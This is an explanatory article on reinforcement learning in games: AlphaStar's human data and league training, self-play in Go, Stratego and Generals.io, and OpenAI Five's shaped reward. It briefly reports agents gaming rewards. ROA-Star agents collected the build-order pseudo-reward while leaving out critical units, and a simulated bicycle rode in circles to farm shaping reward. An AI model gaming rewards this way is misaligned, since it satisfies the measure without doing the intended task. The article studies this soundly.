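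The agents that used reward did slightly better than those that only imitated human play. On a separate Elo scale, with the built-in "very hard" bot at 1,000, imitation alone scored 1,380, and further training on games won by top players raised that to 1,485. The best agent that used reward scored 1,578. DeepMind's supervised policies from 2019 scored 1,545 on this scale, and the final AlphaStar scored 2,968.

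These figures aren't strictly comparable. The new agents had to play all three races, while AlphaStar had a separate network for each, and AlphaStar's training used several orders of magnitude more computing power. Still, a gap of nearly 1,400 points suggests that applying reward to human games produces only a small part of AlphaStar's strength. AlphaStar also needed to play games itself and see the results of actions that humans hadn't tried in theirs.

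Mathieu and colleagues also trained an agent that judged actions with a value function it kept updating to match its own changing policy. Its win rate rose at first, then fell as the policy moved further from the human one. When they used a fixed value function fitted to the human games, the win rate stayed high. This resembles the ablation, where human data helped most when it continued to restrain the agent. The cause may be different, however. An agent that can't play during training can't discover that an action it overrates is bad, whereas the AlphaStar that was free to leave human play could find this out by losing.

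Their experiments also suggest that AlphaStar's designers were right to want variety from the replays. An imitator that learned only from players rated above 6,000 beat the very hard bot 65 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for one that learned from everybody above 3,500. Using only the strong players' wins lowered the figure to 51 per cent. The strong players' games were better but far fewer, with about 65,000 recordings compared with 2.8 million (each game gives two, one from each side). They were most useful for further training after the imitator had learned from the full set.

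### Other StarCraft agents

Nobody appears to have matched AlphaStar in the full game without human data. If the data had only saved DeepMind some time, somebody probably would have done so by now. The projects that came closest to repeating the result mostly followed DeepMind's sequence of imitation and then reinforcement learning, and one of them had to add more human knowledge than DeepMind did.

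For Tencent's TStarBot-X project, Han and colleagues first built a small copy of AlphaStar's training, including the supervised starting policy, the penalty for departing from it and the human strategies. The copy processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. In each of several runs, the main agent settled on one of two early Zerg attacks within a few days. Staying near human play was evidently not enough to keep the agent's strategies varied. Han and colleagues suspect that the agents explored too little.

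Part of the TStarBot-X team's solution was to add more human knowledge. They trained copies of the supervised policy on six selections of replays, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, and started some of the exploiters from these copies. They also wrote rules for certain critical situations and trained the agent to follow them. A person can read in the game's instructions that one unit is strong against another, but an agent may need an enormous number of games to learn it. After 57 days, TStarBot-X won 35 of its 36 games against two Master players and two Grandmasters. It played only Zerg, on one map, and unlike the final AlphaStar, it didn't have to view the game through a camera.

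Computing power and human knowledge may therefore partly substitute for each other. Better training methods can also reduce the computing power needed. *SCC* reports that StarCraft Commander beat Grandmasters and top professionals after training with about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang et al., 2023) claims that its agent, ROA-Star, is stronger than AlphaStar and was trained with orders of magnitude fewer resources. Neither paper claims to have trained its agent without human games.

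The Chinese company SenseTime combined supervised and reinforcement learning in its agent DI-star, which by the company's own assessment reached the level of professionals after five weeks of training. The first agents it released could play only Zerg against Zerg, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The instructions for *mini AlphaStar*, the small-scale reconstruction, also put training on replays before reinforcement learning.

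Before AlphaStar, researchers had also tried to make the full game easier to learn by building human knowledge into the agent. In *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Lee, Tang and colleagues credit their agent's success to combining human knowledge with reinforcement learning. An earlier TStarBot chose among high-level actions that its designers had written by hand, instead of giving individual commands. Such agents could beat built-in bots, which standard reinforcement learning had failed to do. But Vinyals and colleagues noted in 2019 that no StarCraft bot had yet beaten even strong amateurs.

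Recent research has mostly turned to other questions. In *Reflection of Episodes* (2025), an agent learns from experts' experience as well as its own, and *Adaptive Command* (2025) uses language models to adjust a StarCraft II policy during play. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026) is about controlling units in battle, and *Two-Bridge* (2026) is a new benchmark. *Play Like Champions* (2026) uses replays to coach human players and describes games like StarCraft II as a challenge that reinforcement learning has only partially met. *Learning to Play*, a general overview from October 2026, still uses AlphaStar's route from human games to self-play as its example for StarCraft.

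The lack of a comparable agent trained without human data is only moderate evidence that such data is necessary. Few organizations could afford a run on AlphaStar's scale, and those that could had little reason to make training harder by doing without freely available replays.

### Games that programs learned without people

In Go, human data turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play and became stronger than AlphaGo, which had started from human games (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*). DeepMind then used the same approach for chess and the Japanese board game shogi.

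Unlike AlphaStar, however, AlphaGo Zero ran a tree search before each move, exploring possible continuations using the exact rules of Go. The search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the network learned to predict the search's choices. The improved network then made the next search better. AlphaGo Zero thus generated for itself the expert examples that AlphaStar got from people.

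Go is also easier to learn from scratch. Two programs that play random moves will still finish a game, and the final score shows which one won, so even the weakest players get useful feedback. In StarCraft, a player has to destroy every enemy building to win, which random commands will almost never achieve.

DeepMind chose not to use search in AlphaStar. Search needs a model of what will happen next, which in StarCraft includes the actions of an opponent the player mostly can't see. Vinyals and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid the problems an imperfect model would cause.

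Mathieu and colleagues later tried search with a learned model of the game. Using search only to choose moves during a match helped, raising one agent's rating from 1,425 to 1,578. But when they trained the policy on the search's choices, as AlphaGo Zero had done, the policy soon collapsed into a few actions whose value it overestimated. A second round of search and imitation made the agent no better than the first. The cycle that replaced human experts in Go therefore failed here, although it might have worked better if the agents had been able to play games and correct their mistakes.

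DeepMind's DeepNash learned the board game Stratego without human games or search, so search can't be the whole explanation. Stratego players can't see which enemy piece is which, so hidden information alone doesn't make human data necessary either. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) classes DeepNash's method as a regularized policy gradient, meaning that an extra term in training restrains how the policy changes.

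Another Stratego program, by Sokota and colleagues, reached superhuman level with a related method that included a KL penalty for moving away from the agent's own previous policy. AlphaStar's penalty may have both stabilized training and supplied strategies worth trying, and in Stratego a penalty that used no human games could provide the stability. Han and colleagues found a hint of this in StarCraft as well, where TStarBot-X improved faster after they added the same kind of penalty for its last 15 days of training. DeepMind's ablation doesn't separate the two effects, because it includes no version that stayed close to its own earlier policy instead of the human one.

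The closest equivalent to a StarCraft agent trained without human data is the agent Straka and colleagues built for Generals.io, a simple real-time strategy game. Each player starts with a base, called a general, on a mostly hidden grid and wins by capturing the enemy's general. The agent learned only from wins and losses, and always trained against its own current policy. Over two months on the game's public ranking, it won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 rated games, and it beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18.

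Even this agent couldn't learn from ordinary games at first. Straka and colleagues explain that a random policy captures the enemy's general too rarely for wins and losses to provide enough feedback to get started. They solved this with a curriculum that began with the two generals only two to six cells apart, where an agent can win almost by accident. Once the agent could beat a random opponent in 60 per cent of test games, they moved the generals further apart, and continued in stages until the distances matched the real game. The close starting positions got the agent its first wins, as human replays had done for AlphaStar.

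Straka and Schmid's 2025 agent still imitated expert replays before reinforcement learning. It also received rewards for intermediate progress, because without them self-play had led to an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit, much like the early attacks that Tencent's copy of AlphaStar got stuck on. Straka and colleagues later trained an agent without expert replays or intermediate rewards. It beat the 2025 agent in 22 of 23 games and lost the other because of a connection failure. They attribute their success without these aids partly to having enough computing power.

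Generals.io takes relatively little computing power to learn. A move consists of choosing a square, a direction and whether to send all or half of the army there, so the agent has fewer than 5,000 options at a time, compared with AlphaStar's 10²⁶. One graphics processor can simulate more than 40 million turns of the game per second, and training took seven days on four of them. It's an open question whether a curriculum and much more computing power would do the same for StarCraft. DeepMind's version without human data had no curriculum and trained for about two days. Its failure shows that plain self-play was a poor way to start, but it doesn't rule out other good ways to start without human games.

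## How did the AlphaStar league choose opponents, and what did that change?

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league because an agent that plays only itself can keep beating its latest version without becoming a better player. StarCraft strategies often beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors: A defeats B, B defeats C, and C defeats A. In self-play, an agent that relies on A will learn C, then B, and then A again. Each change raises its win rate against the policy it has just been playing, which is what self-play trains it to do.

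DeepMind's October 2019 post, *AlphaStar*, says the most obvious danger of self-play is forgetting, in which an agent improves against its current self but can no longer beat an earlier version. The post also explains how simple reinforcement learning can narrow an agent's play. Training concentrates on the strategies that are easier to improve, and the others do worse for lack of practice, which makes them seem even less worth playing.

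### Best responses and equilibria

A best response to an opponent is the policy that earns the highest expected reward against it. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always chooses rock is to always choose paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. In this game, both players reach it by choosing each option with probability one third. A player who does this breaks even on average against every opponent, even one who always chooses rock and would lose every game to a player who always chose paper.

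Fictitious play, a method from 1951, approaches an equilibrium by making each new policy a best response to an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first policy plays rock, the best response is paper, and the best response to an even mixture of rock and paper is paper again. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors do equally well. If the next policy plays scissors, the following ones do too, until scissors is common enough that rock becomes the best response. The newest policy keeps cycling through the three moves but stays on each one for longer, and the proportions across all the policies approach one third each.

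Vinyals and colleagues cite the result that this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The result doesn't apply to the newest policy alone, which in the example always plays one option and so always loses to another. This matters for AlphaStar because a single network for each race played the rated games against people. A network can choose among strategies at random, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will choose them in the right proportions.

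DeepMind had followed the theory more closely in its earlier matches against professionals. According to its January 2019 post, *AlphaStar*, it drew the agents for those matches from the Nash mixture of the whole league, without replacement. A player who learned to beat one agent would therefore have faced a different one in the next game.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, fitted several of these methods into one framework, Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO). PSRO keeps a pool of policies and a table of how well each does against the others. In every round it uses the table to give each policy a probability, trains a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities, and adds the result to the pool. The choice of probabilities determines the method:

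| Opponents in training | Method |
|---|---|
| The policy now being trained | Independent reinforcement learning (here, self-play) |
| Only the latest finished policy | Iterated best response |
| All finished policies, equally often | Fictitious play |
| The Nash mixture of the finished policies | Double oracle |

Lanctot and colleagues objected that fictitious play gives every old policy the same weight, whether or not there is anything left to learn from it. They also noted that double oracle can leave a policy out of the mixture entirely, so the new agent never learns to deal with it. As a compromise, they guaranteed every policy in the pool a small minimum probability of being chosen.

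AlphaStar's league belongs to the same family of methods. Vinyals and colleagues describe PSRO as related work and say the league differs by specifying particular targets for its best responses. Lanctot and colleagues had pointed out that an agent trained from scratch in every round may have to relearn the basics. The league avoided this problem because its main agents trained continuously and its exploiters started from the supervised policy, so none of them had to relearn how to build a base.

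### Choosing opponents by win rate

Under plain fictitious self-play, an agent spends many of its games on opponents that it beats almost every time. DeepMind replaced the equal mixture with prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which chooses a past opponent B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

Here x_B is the agent's current chance of beating B, and the sum runs over all the candidates C. The function f decides which opponents deserve attention, and DeepMind used two versions of it:

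- f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p
- f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

Suppose the league has three past players, which the agent beats 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. With p = 2, the first formula gives them weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. Dividing by the total of 0.90 gives their shares of the agent's games:

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal mixture | (1 − x)², hardest first | x(1 − x), closest match first |
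|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The exponent p controls how strongly the hard weighting favours the hardest opponent. At p = 1, the hardest of the three would get 57 per cent of the games, and at p = 4 it would get 87 per cent. An opponent that the agent always beats has a weight of zero, so it isn't chosen unless the agent starts losing to it again. DeepMind re-estimated the win rates continuously, so PFSP could respond as the agent forgot how to beat an opponent.

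The hard weighting was the default, but a weak agent would lose nearly all its games under it. If an agent loses every game, every return is −1, the value function learns to predict −1, and no action appears better than expected, so the policy gradient has almost nothing to strengthen. DeepMind used the second weighting, x(1 − x), for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling. It is the variance of a result that counts 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so it is highest when the outcome is least predictable.

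### The members of the league

Twelve agents trained at the same time, four for each race. The league periodically saved a frozen copy of an agent as a new "player" that others could face.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | Themselves, each other and all past players | Main agents, current and past | All past players |
| Copy frozen | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
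| Reset to the supervised policy | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with a probability of 25% |

A main agent played 35 per cent of its games as self-play, which included games between the current main agents of the three races. Another 50 per cent used PFSP against all past players. The remaining 15 per cent used PFSP against past main exploiters and "forgotten" players, meaning past main agents that it could no longer beat. When there were no forgotten players or strong exploiters, the agent used this 15 per cent for self-play instead, which raised self-play to half of its games.

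Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. If an exploiter's chance of winning was below 20 per cent, it could play older copies of the main agents, chosen with the x(1 − x) weighting, until it was strong enough to learn from the current ones. League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle. No main exploiter targeted them, so they could rely on tricks that a prepared opponent would easily defeat.

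All these agents received the same reward for winning, and the main agents also received pseudo-rewards for following human strategies. The exploiters played to win, and their reward didn't depend on whether a main agent improved, although DeepMind's October post says that playing to win is not enough and compares exploiters to friends who help someone practise by exposing their flaws. The exploiters helped because DeepMind's matchmaking gave each one a narrow set of opponents, then used the trained exploiters as practice opponents for the main agents.

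According to DeepMind's January post, each agent in the earlier league had its own learning objective, which could change during training. One agent might have to beat a particular competitor, while another might have to beat a range of competitors and build more of a certain unit. In the final league, by contrast, Vinyals and colleagues say that the three types of agent differed only in their opponents, when they were copied and how likely they were to be reset. The exploiters' variety therefore came mostly from matchmaking and resets.

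Each reset returned an exploiter to the supervised policy, so it had to develop each exploit from human play in a short time. At about 50,000 steps a second, 4 billion steps take roughly 22 hours, so a main exploiter had less than a day to get from imitating human players to beating the main agents. A league exploiter lasted about two days on average, though some ran much longer. The KL penalty also discouraged both types from moving far from the human policy. The exploiters might well have missed weaknesses that took a week of practice to exploit, or styles unlike anything in the replays.

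Most exploiters probably ran out of time before reaching their 70 per cent targets. If every copy had come from the time limits alone, 44 days at that speed would have produced about 1,000 players, and exploiters that reached their targets early would have added more. DeepMind reports almost 900. This inference is rough because the training speed is approximate and interruptions would have lowered the count.

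### What exploiters and past opponents contributed

DeepMind tested the league in the same small-scale setup it had used to test the human data. The baseline was the agent trained with all the human data, which had rated 1,540.

| League | Main agent's test Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

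Relative population performance compares whole leagues instead of single agents. Each league picks the best mixture of its players against the other, and the measure is the share of games it can then expect to win, counting a draw as half. If one league has players for rock, paper and scissors and the other has only rock and paper, the first should play paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. It can then expect to win 67 per cent, even though all three options are equally good in the full game. A league therefore scores lower if its strategies have gaps. Vinyals and colleagues don't say which opposing league they used to calculate their percentages, so the order of the three results is easier to interpret than their size.

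Exploiters added 284 Elo points in total, a large gain, though less than the 520 points added by the KL penalty and the human strategies z. The figure may overstate what exploiters contribute in general, because 20 of the 57 test agents were league exploiters from the full training run, and an agent that had practised against exploiters would have been better prepared for them. Some of the gain may also come from the extra training that exploiters add. DeepMind reports no league of main agents alone with the same total computing power.

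A separate comparison left out the exploiters and varied only how a main agent chose its opponents. For each method, DeepMind also measured forgetting by taking the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaging it over training.

| Opponents | Test Elo | Worst win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
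| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

PFSP scored 130 Elo points higher than the equal mixture, presumably because it wasted fewer games on easy opponents. Pure self-play scored far higher than both. In self-play, the opponent is a current copy of the agent, so it is always an even match and improves as fast as the agent does. But the self-play agent also forgot how to beat older strategies, and typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its earlier versions. Adding PFSP to self-play raised Elo by only 21 points but almost eliminated this forgetting.

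Playing past opponents raised Elo only slightly, but Elo averages over many test games, so a player can have a high rating and still lose reliably to one strategy. Two days of training may also be too short for cycles in strategy to do much harm, so the advantage of mixing in past opponents might have grown in a longer run.

### How play changed over 44 days

In the full run, DeepMind looked for cycles by repeatedly calculating the Nash mixture of all the players in the league. The mixture gave most of its weight to recent players. If strategies had gone in circles, old players would have kept returning to it because they could beat the new ones. For example, the league created main player 40 on day 20, and the player entered the mixture then but dropped out five days later, when newer players had completely surpassed it. The earlier league had shown the same pattern over its 14 days.

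Vinyals and colleagues also counted cycles, in which player A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70 per cent of the time. They found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents. Almost 900 players make about 120 million possible trios, so roughly one in 40 formed a cycle. Among the main agents' copies, the proportion was probably below one in 10,000. StarCraft strategies evidently do form cycles, but the main agents mostly avoided them, with newer copies consistently beating older ones.

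Exploiters also switched rapidly between combinations of units, as one would expect from agents that kept starting afresh, while the main agents changed more gradually. As an example of how strategies could change, the January post reports that early agents in the first league favoured risky attacks such as cannon rushes. Later agents dropped these and instead built more workers or sacrificed two aircraft to disrupt the enemy's economy.

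It's less clear that a single main agent could play a wide range of strategies by the end, since training in a varied league doesn't guarantee a versatile agent. Han and colleagues counted the units in AlphaStar's published games against people and found that its Zerg agent built only four types of fighting or support unit in all its games against other Zerg players: roaches, zerglings, ravagers and queens. They caution that the training distribution may have biased these numbers.

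Vinyals and colleagues present two further signs that the main agents became more robust. The agents beat a growing share of the 17 hand-picked strategies that DeepMind had kept out of the league, and the main exploiters did worse against the agents over time. But the main agents accumulated weeks of training, while a main exploiter had to start over about once a day. The exploiters' falling win rates could therefore mean that the agents' weaknesses had disappeared, or that a day was no longer long enough to find them.

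Later work favours the second explanation, at least in part. Huang and colleagues found the same decline in their own reconstruction of AlphaStar's league, then trained better exploiters that kept finding weaknesses. They also note that people had beaten the original AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, even though DeepMind's 17 test strategies included one. The Nash results can't show which explanation is right because they cover only strategies that agents in the league had found.

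### The same reward with different opponents

To a learning agent, an opponent is part of the environment. Lanctot and colleagues note that once the other players' policies are fixed, finding a best response is an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning problem. Changing the opponents therefore changes which policy earns the most reward, even if the reward for a win stays at +1.

The following hypothetical agents show how much this can matter:

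| Agent | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90% | 90% | 10% | 63% |
| Generalist | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The specialist earns more reward than the generalist if the three opponents appear equally often, but less if C is the only opponent. Under PFSP with p = 2, the specialist would play almost 98 per cent of its games against C, so training would push it to improve against C, even if its results against A and B got somewhat worse.

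For a fixed pool of opponents, it's possible to work out what the hard weighting maximizes. Write ∇x_B for the direction in which the policy's parameters must change to raise the win rate against B fastest. Playing B with a weight of (1 − x_B)^p pushes the parameters in the direction

Σ (1 − x_B)^p · ∇x_B

PFSP also divides the weights by their total, but this only changes the size of the step. Since the derivative of (1 − x)^(p+1) is −(p + 1)(1 − x)^p, the direction above is exactly the one that most quickly reduces

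L = Σ (1 − x_B)^(p+1)

Without draws, 1 − x_B is the agent's loss rate against B. With p = 0, L is the sum of the loss rates, so reducing it improves the average result. With p = 2, L is the sum of their cubes, which is 0.73 for the specialist and 0.19 for the generalist, so the generalist is now clearly better. As p grows, the largest loss rate dominates the sum, and the objective approaches maximizing the agent's worst result. Vinyals and colleagues likewise describe the hard weighting as a smooth approximation of max–min optimization, whereas fictitious self-play aims to improve the average.

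They wanted this because exploits are rare. If one of 900 equally weighted players beat the agent every time, fixing that weakness would raise the agent's average win rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Training on the average could therefore leave the weakness in place.

AlphaStar's real objective was more complicated than L because the pool kept growing, at least half of a main agent's games didn't use ordinary PFSP, and the main agents were also penalized for departing from human play. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) interprets the league as a curriculum, a changing series of tasks in which the agents that attack the main agent help determine what it learns next. On that reading, there was no single best policy for training to approach.

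Whether AlphaStar scored near the best possible reward depended on its opponent. A league exploiter could score close to the maximum against the players it trained on but lose badly to a simple counter-strategy. A main agent trained for its worst cases would probably win less against any one opponent than it could have, just as the equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Both were reward maximizers in the weakest sense, because both were trained with the same reward for winning. One became an early-attack specialist and the other an all-round player largely because people had written different schedules of opponents for them.

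### Cost and later leagues

Nine of the league's twelve agents existed to train the other three. Each of the twelve ran on 32 of Google's specialized processors for 44 days, so three quarters of the league's computing power went into agents that DeepMind never intended to enter in rated games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that having three types of agent significantly increases the computation. Han and colleagues think the effort spent on AlphaStar's main exploiters should have gone elsewhere, because those agents could rarely catch up with the main agents later in training.

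Several projects have tried to make the exploiters more useful. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) builds on AlphaStar's league and aims to train agents with less data. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) applies league training to simulated football, and suggests rewarding one exploiter for attacking and another for defending, so that they test different parts of the main agent's game. Research on the wider PSRO family continues, including *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

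In StarCraft, the resets caused problems when researchers had less computing power. Han and colleagues calculated that their TStarBot-X system would need more than ten days to train exploiters for as many steps between resets as AlphaStar's had. With shorter periods, the exploiters were too weak to challenge the main agent, which was never reset, so the researchers let some exploiters build on earlier ones. At each reset, an "adaptive evolutionary exploiter" continued from a past exploiter that beat the main agent in 20 to 50 per cent of games, or from its supervised starting policy if there was no such exploiter.

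This change let a line of exploiters develop one strategy over many periods, so their exploits were less tied to human play. It also kept them competitive with the main agent for the whole 57 days. In shorter test runs, a league with the new exploiters produced stronger main agents than Han and colleagues' small copy of AlphaStar's league, although each new exploiter had only half as many processors. Some of the improvement came from starting many of the new exploiters with policies learned from selected human replays.

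Huang and colleagues kept AlphaStar's kind of exploiter in ROA-Star but added two groups of exploiters with directed searches. Each new exploiter received one human strategy z and kept it until its next reset. One group used strategies with which the main agent already won often. It started from the main agent's parameters and looked for flaws in the details of that agent's play. The other group started from the supervised policy and used strategies that the main agent executed poorly, to find strategic gaps.

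Huang and colleagues found that agents could collect the pseudo-reward for following z, the human plan, by building the common units in its build order and leaving out the critical ones. They therefore rewarded only the part of the build order before the first mistake, and added a training term that raised the probability of the correct next item.

ROA-Star also learned to predict the opponent's hidden strategy and received a reward for scouting that made the prediction more accurate. After ten days, Huang and colleagues tested its main agent and the one from their reconstruction of AlphaStar against every player from both leagues. ROA-Star won 84 per cent of its games on average, compared with 70 per cent for the reconstruction. Against each agent's hardest opponent, ROA-Star won 44 per cent of its games and the reconstruction won 1 per cent, so the reconstruction still had the type of weakness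 that the league was supposed to remove.

The comparison favours ROA-Star somewhat, since the reconstructed agent had never practised against ROA-Star's exploiters, and ten days of training is much less than AlphaStar's 44. The reduction in computing power also looks smaller than the "orders of magnitude" Huang and colleagues claim. By their figures, each AlphaStar agent processed 50,000 steps a second and each ROA-Star agent 11,000, a factor of less than five, and ROA-Star trained for longer, at 50 days. It also played only Protoss against Protoss, so it didn't need separate agents for the other two races.

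Huang and colleagues then asked three professional players to play 20 games each against the finished ROA-Star, and encouraged them to look for its weaknesses in many ways. The agent led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played, and it finished with two results of 10–10 and one of 12–8.

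## What did OpenAI Five's shaped reward pay for?

OpenAI Five had no league of exploiters and no human games to imitate, so its designers put much of their guidance into the reward. They wanted a policy with the best possible chance of beating professional players, but Berner and colleagues explain that they trained it on a shaped reward, which makes learning easier by giving credit for intermediate results as well as for winning.

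Shaping helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which of about 20,000 steps led to a win or a loss. Earning a little gold in the third minute may help a team win 40 minutes later, but so may thousands of other actions by its five heroes. If the gold brings a reward, training can reinforce the action that earned it without waiting for the result of the game.

OpenAI's team used its knowledge of Dota 2 to write the list of rewards at the start of the project, and made only minor changes later. According to OpenAI (2018), the list consisted mostly of statistics that human players watch to judge how they are doing, such as net worth, kills and deaths. OpenAI Five therefore learned from human opinions about good play, though not from human games.

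### The list of rewards

These are the main entries:

| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Reducing the enemy's ancient from full health to zero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the type | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining the item that Roshan drops | 5 | Every hero on the team |
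| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero concerned |
| Gaining experience, which raises a hero's level | 0.002 per unit | The hero concerned |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |
| Landing the killing blow on an enemy soldier (a "last hit") | −0.16 | The hero concerned |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | The hero concerned |

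Only the relative sizes of the rewards matter, because OpenAI rescaled them during training. Destroying one of the lowest-valued towers, at 2.25, gives each of the five heroes as much reward as earning 375 gold. Two thirds of the reward for a building comes gradually as it loses health, so attacking a tower earns some reward even if the tower survives.

The reward for health follows a curve. Losing the first tenth of a full health bar lowers the hero's reward by about 0.10, while losing the last tenth lowers it by about 0.44, so damage matters most when the hero is close to death. OpenAI set this curve once and never tuned it.

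OpenAI Five received a negative reward for killing an enemy hero because a kill also brings gold and experience, and OpenAI thought the reward for these alone was too large. If a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience, for example, the gold adds 1.8 and the experience adds 0.4, for a total of 2.2. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 1.6, which is still a large reward. Last hits have a similar correction, which brings the total for each one down to about 0.4.

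OpenAI used the lane penalty in a training exercise that assigned heroes at random to some of the three lanes, the paths between the bases. A hero lost more reward for spending ten seconds in the wrong lane than for dying.

### What the other team earned, and when

OpenAI then subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. When one team destroys a tower worth 2.25, its heroes get 2.25 each and the defenders lose 2.25 each. The reward is 5 for winning and -5 for losing.

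For the kill in the example, the effects are as follows:

| Hero | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Killer | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Each of the killer's four teammates | 0 | 0.2 |
| Victim | −1 | −1.32 |
| Each of the victim's four teammates | 0 | −0.32 |

OpenAI made the ten players' rewards add up to zero to stop the teams from finding situations that rewarded them both. Otherwise, two teams could have collected plenty of reward by earning gold at opposite ends of the map and leaving each other alone. Under the zero-sum reward, equal amounts of gold cancel out, and a team gains reward only by getting ahead of the other.

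A second adjustment dealt with time. Heroes become so much stronger during a game that one who struggled to kill a single soldier at the start can later kill a group with one blow. Late play therefore produces more gold, experience and kills, and training would have concentrated on it at the expense of the opening. To compensate, OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

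0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. A barracks is worth 6 at the very start, 3.6 after ten minutes and about 1.3 after 30 minutes. The win is worth 5 throughout.

The time factor makes the intermediate rewards less dominant than they appear in the list. Suppose a team destroys a 2.25-point tower at 10 minutes, a 3-point tower at 20 minutes, and a 4.5-point tower and a barracks at 30 minutes. The four buildings would be worth 15.75 points without the time factor, but with it they give each hero 4.7, slightly less than the win.

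### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards can easily change which behavior is best. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate this with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Repeating this forever earns more than going to the goal.

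Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

The remedy is to charge for going back as much as going forward paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this into a general rule. Give every state s of the game a number Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add the reward

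F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Their theorem states that any policy that is best with the added rewards is also best without them, and the reverse.

The proof is easiest to see by adding up the extra rewards over a whole game. With the discounting, they come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens with Φ(s₂) and every later state except the last. If the potential is zero once the game is over, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the game started. Every policy's expected total therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. As Klassen points out, a nearly best policy under the shaped reward is therefore also nearly best under the original one.

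In the bicycle example, if the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the total reward is 2 for a move forward and −4 for a move back. Going forward and back then adds up to −2, the same as without the added reward.

The theorem holds for any potential, but some potentials help the agent more than others. The ideal potential is the expected return of the best policy from each state. With it, the highest expected total shaped reward from any state is zero, so the agent would need to look only at the next expected reward, which is zero for a best action and negative for a mistake. Nobody knows this potential in advance, but a rough estimate of who is winning can replace it. In Dota 2, gold, experience and surviving towers give a reasonable estimate, which is presumably why people watch them.

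### Why OpenAI Five had no such guarantee

Berner and colleagues say they modelled their shaped reward loosely on this method but that its guarantee doesn't apply. They don't explain why, but several of the rewards clearly break the rule.

The lane penalty is the simplest case. A hero that spends ten seconds in the wrong lane and returns to the same spot has lost 1.5 and never gets it back. With a potential and no discounting, any loop that ends in the state where it began must add up to zero. (The game clock has moved on, of course, but a potential based on the clock alone couldn't charge one hero for being in the wrong lane and let another off.)

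The reward for gold also breaks the rule. Heroes got reward for gaining gold but lost none when they spent or lost it. A hero that gains 100 gold, loses it and earns it again collects 1.2 in reward and ends up with 100 gold. A potential based on gold in hand would have given it 0.6.

Defining the potential as all the gold a hero has ever earned, which never falls, would preserve the guarantee only if the potential returned to zero at the end of the game. The agent would then lose all the reward it had received for gold. OpenAI made no such deduction for gold, experience or destroyed towers. The rewards for these stayed in the agent's total, so two policies that won equally often could have different returns.

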